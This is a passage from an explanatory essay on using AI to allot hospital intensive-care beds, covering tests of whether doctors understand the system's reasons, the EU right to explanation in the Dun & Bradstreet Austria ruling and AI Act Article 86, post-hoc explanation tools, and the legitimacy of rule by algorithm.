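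Reasons aren't necessarily bad just because people can be won over to either side. In a close case, each side may have good reasons that a doctor hadn't considered, so she should hear both sides before deciding, and preferably have someone else check the facts.

Another test is whether the agreement lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the agreement was gone, but the AI's effect had lasted at least as well as the humans'. The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections.

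Waiting to see whether the doctors still agree is a weak test on its own, because people forget good arguments and can hold on to prejudices for life. The doctors would learn more if they spent that time hearing criticism from someone who didn't help build the system and hadn't used it to prepare the criticism. The critic should see the system's whole argument and have time to check its claims. If a doctor still agrees after hearing the best objections, and can answer them herself, she is probably relying on the reasons.

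The third test is whether people can apply the reasons to new cases, an ability Hills includes in her account of moral understanding. Suppose the system has convinced a doctor that years of life gained should decide who gets a bed. The hospital then asks her to choose between a healthy woman of 70, who would gain 15 years, and a man of 40 with a fatal disease, who would gain five. She will choose the woman if she understood the reason, but the man if she only concluded that younger patients go first.

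The doctor could pass this test and still be wrong, since people can also apply a bad principle consistently. So the hospital should include cases where she may not want to accept what the principle implies. Two patients of 40 might have the same chance of surviving intensive care, but one has a lifelong disability that will shorten her life by ten years. The principle the doctor has accepted would give the bed to the other patient. If the doctor refuses to make that choice, she will have to explain what matters besides years of life, or admit that she agreed with the system's earlier choices but not with its reason for them.

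## What explanation is owed to the people a decision affects

The hospital can spend months training its doctors and testing whether they understand the system, but the daughter has no such training and hears about the decision only after it has taken effect. People in the European Union have had a right to some explanation of automated decisions since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, began to apply. In a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court spelled out what the explanation must contain.

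### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria turned down a customer, called CK in the court case, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It said the rest was protected as a trade secret. According to a court in Vienna, the information CK received showed very good credit, so it couldn't explain the refusal.

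In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had told CK too little. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, she went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

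The Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, how much of this the law requires. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. A firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise form that they can easily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement. The hospital therefore couldn't satisfy the law by giving the daughter its log.

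The Court reasoned that people need an explanation because they have the right to contest a fully automated decision and can't do so properly unless they understand the reasons for it. They must at least be able to tell which of their data the firm used and, as the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is a contrastive reason. CK might have learned, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. A firm can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are too complex.

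A firm that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's data must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

The Vienna judges had also worried that a firm could send a false explanation without being caught. An official who sees the formula for a credit score can detect the falsehood. If the official received the hospital's 2 × 10¹⁵ operations instead, they could, like Susan, confirm the arithmetic but not the explanation.

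### The bed list under two laws

The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It may apply if a doctor signs whatever the system produces, but may not if she studies the bed list and changes it where she disagrees. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score is an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions that use health data. It doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so the father's right to an explanation could end at his death unless national law provides otherwise.

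Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, reaches further in one respect, because it can apply even when a doctor has the final say. It covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, which would probably cover the bed system. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

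Article 86 has probably been in force since August 2026 but will have no practical effect until December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the requirements for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amending text on EUR-Lex doesn't mention Article 86, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without those the right has nothing to apply to. Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring theirs into line.

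The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from CK's case should also apply to Article 86, because both concern a "right to explanation" and require the explanation to be meaningful. If courts agree, a hospital will owe families much the same explanation under either law.

### Whether a system with no short account could comply

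If the hospital's system were like the table made by tossing coins, no short account of it would be faithful. The hospital could still tell the family which facts about the father it had used, and that he would have got a bed if his file hadn't listed diabetes. A national court might accept that, given the Court's remark about different data. But the hospital would also have to explain the principles it actually applied, and a table of coin tosses has none. The Court didn't have to resolve this conflict, because CK's score came from a formula the agency could have summarised.

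The purpose of the right suggests that the answer about diabetes wouldn't always be enough. The daughter can use it if the file is wrong and her father isn't diabetic. If the file is right, she needs to know whether diabetes counts against patients in general before she can argue that it shouldn't. With a language model, the accurate answer might be that her father would have got a bed if a nurse had worded a note differently. That wouldn't help the daughter understand the refusal, but it would give her strong grounds to contest it.

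Many firms explain an opaque model with a second, simpler one. A tool called LIME changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a short weighted sum that approximates the model for similar cases. For a diagnosis, it might produce "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) reports that, according to the developers of such tools, there is typically no direct connection between the features that cause a decision and those the explanation mentions. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to explain the principles "actually applied". A language model's explanation of its own output has a similar weakness.

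A hospital that bought such a system would therefore be taking a legal risk. It couldn't use the system's complexity as a defence, and its best hope would be a judge who accepted contrastive reasons alone. Lenders in the United States seem to have avoided a similar risk. When they refuse credit, they must tell the applicant which features of the application mattered most. According to *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023), they typically use interpretable models instead of neural networks.

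### Whether people meet the same standard

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposals for regulating AI set a double standard by demanding more explanation from AI than from people. No law requires a doctor to describe what happened in her brain when she made a decision. Human decisions often rest on hunches and personal impressions, and people are frequently wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards.

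An experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows how easily this happens. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A doctor who says she refused the father because of his lungs could be just as mistaken.

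Zerilli later proposed that an explanation of a machine's decisions is good enough if it predicts them at least as accurately as people's explanations predict their own decisions. This standard treats machines and people alike, but the hospital could meet it easily. The sentence about putting survival first could pass even if it were wrong about every patient on dialysis.

Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for machines is justified in some situations. One reason for a higher standard is scale, since a prejudiced doctor harms the patients she sees, while a fault in a model that 200 hospitals use can harm patients in all of them at once. People also have long experience of how other people make mistakes. A colleague can often tell that a doctor is exhausted or dislikes a patient, but has no comparable sense of when a language model is about to fail.

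Another difference, according to Peters, is that people who give a reason for a decision often commit themselves to it and then try to act consistently with it, partly so that others can predict what they will do. A doctor who tells the daughter that lung function decided the case will feel some pressure to give lung function the same importance with the next patient. The systems that generate explanations for AI don't regulate the AI's later decisions in this way. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent and trustworthy than machines, and accepts that machines might still be more so overall.

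The argument supports trust in the doctor's future decisions more than in her explanation of this one. If she really refused the father because of his age, her resolve to judge by lung function may protect the next patient, but the daughter was still given a false explanation. Developers may be able to bring an AI system's later decisions closer to the reasons it has given. They could put those reasons into its prompt, or train it to decide in line with them, and then test whether it does.

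Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that AI should be compared with experts rather than ordinary people. Patients reasonably rely on specialists whose reasoning they couldn't follow without years of training. If people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, Ross argues, other evidence of trustworthiness might replace it, much as computational reliabilists say. But a specialist's reasoning is opaque mainly to outsiders. A patient can ask a second specialist whether the first one's reasons make sense. If no specialist can follow the AI system either, the patient loses that safeguard and has to rely on the system's record.

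### What the people who decide owe to others

A decision-maker can disclose everything about how they made a decision and still treat someone badly. Grant and colleagues imagine a judge who decides bail by flipping a coin and openly says so. She wrongs the defendant because she ignores his rights and interests in a decision that matters greatly to him. On Grant and colleagues' view, anyone who makes such a decision owes the person affected *due consideration*, which means using a procedure that responds properly to that person's moral claims.

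Some of these claims depend on facts about the person. An innocent defendant should go free, and since courts can get the facts wrong, they also owe him safeguards that keep the risk of a mistake acceptably low. Other claims limit how anyone may decide, whatever the facts are. A prosecutor who uses an illegal wiretap treats even a guilty defendant unfairly. A hospital might likewise wrong a patient by counting her poverty against her, even if she would not have gotten a bed anyway.

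To respect such claims, the hospital needs to know which rules its system follows, including rules that rarely apply. Grant and colleagues give the example of a system that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend, regardless of other evidence. The name is so rare that the rule would barely affect the system's statistics, but it would still give courts a reason not to use the system.

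This is a demanding standard for a large model, since nobody can list every rare rule it follows. Grant and colleagues call the resulting reason against opaque systems strong, though other considerations can override it. One such consideration, which comes from their account of safeguards, is that a readable scorecard might wrongly refuse more patients than an opaque system. To weigh this, the hospital would have to know both error rates, and Enoch's argument for deference faces the same difficulty.

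Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts instead from what affected people need. She argues that they must be able to look after their own interests within institutions that have power over them, which she calls *informed self-advocacy*. They need to know the rules beforehand so they can plan, and to learn afterwards how an institution applied them so they can object to mistakes and unfairness. Grant and colleagues take this to rule out any model whose general rules nobody can make known. The right doesn't require anyone to know the rare exceptions, so an institution could respect it without having found the rule about Aloysius.

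Knowing the rules in advance is of little use to a father who arrives at a hospital by ambulance and can't make himself younger. It is more useful to a job applicant, and Vredenburgh argues that employers owe applicants an explanation, though Grant and colleagues doubt it. The father needs to be able to object afterwards, and a contrastive reason may not be enough for that. If he learns only that he would have got a bed at 50, he can't tell whether the hospital values years of life or uses age as a rough guide to survival, and he would need a different objection to each.

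### Rules agreed beforehand and appeals heard afterwards

A hospital could treat every patient considerately and still lack the authority to let a machine decide. John Danaher raises this problem for public institutions in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) ("algocracy" means rule by algorithms). He argues that a legitimate public procedure must let the people subject to it take part in it and understand it, as well as produce good results, and that relying on complex algorithms makes it harder for people to do either.

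Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund argues that even if some people know best how to govern, others can reasonably refuse to accept that as a reason to obey them. A system that assigns the beds to save the most years of life gets good results by the nurse's standard. But the chaplain rejects that standard, so the hospital can't use those results to show him that it has the right to use the system.

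Danaher doubts that people could resist such systems, or accommodate them by means such as human review, without sacrificing other things they value. But citizens already accept some procedures whose individual results they can't follow. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and Parliament can change the rules about juries at any time. A defender of the hospital can argue that its system is similarly legitimate if the public can approve it in advance, audit it, and revoke it. Selbst and Barocas, whose work Grant and colleagues discuss, think people gain more from learning how an institution developed a model and uses it than from learning how the model works.

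The comparison with juries holds only in part. People who approve trial by jury know roughly what twelve jurors do in a closed room, whereas people who approve a language model can know its purpose, its test results and who is responsible for it, but not the rule it follows. Their approval would be closer to the manager's deference than to the nurse's agreement.

The hospital can reduce how much patients have to take on trust. Months ahead, doctors, patients' groups and elected officials could settle the weights for survival, years of life and waiting time, and rule out any use of a patient's income. The model would only forecast survival and years gained, and a public scorecard would turn its forecasts into a list. Danaher's objection is much weaker here, because citizens can follow everything except the forecasts. If the model picks the 40 patients itself instead, the agreed rule is only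 an instruction in its prompt, and the people who approved the rule can't tell from the list whether the model followed it.

An appeal panel that has the father's file and the agreed rule can judge whether he should have had a bed, even if nobody can say why the system refused him. It can also order a rerun of his case with one fact changed. Each appeal adds to the evidence about the system, but families who complain aren't typical, so the panel should also review a random sample of refusals.

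An appeal heard the next morning may come too late for the father. The hospital could allot 39 beds immediately and keep the last one free for an hour while a doctor hears urgent objections, though a patient who needs that bed might get worse in the meantime. If no bed is held, a successful appeal can bring the family only an apology, perhaps compensation, and a change that protects later patients. The public's power to switch off the system also depends on whether the hospital can manage without it. Doctors who haven't allotted beds for five years may no longer be able to do it well when the public votes to switch the system off.
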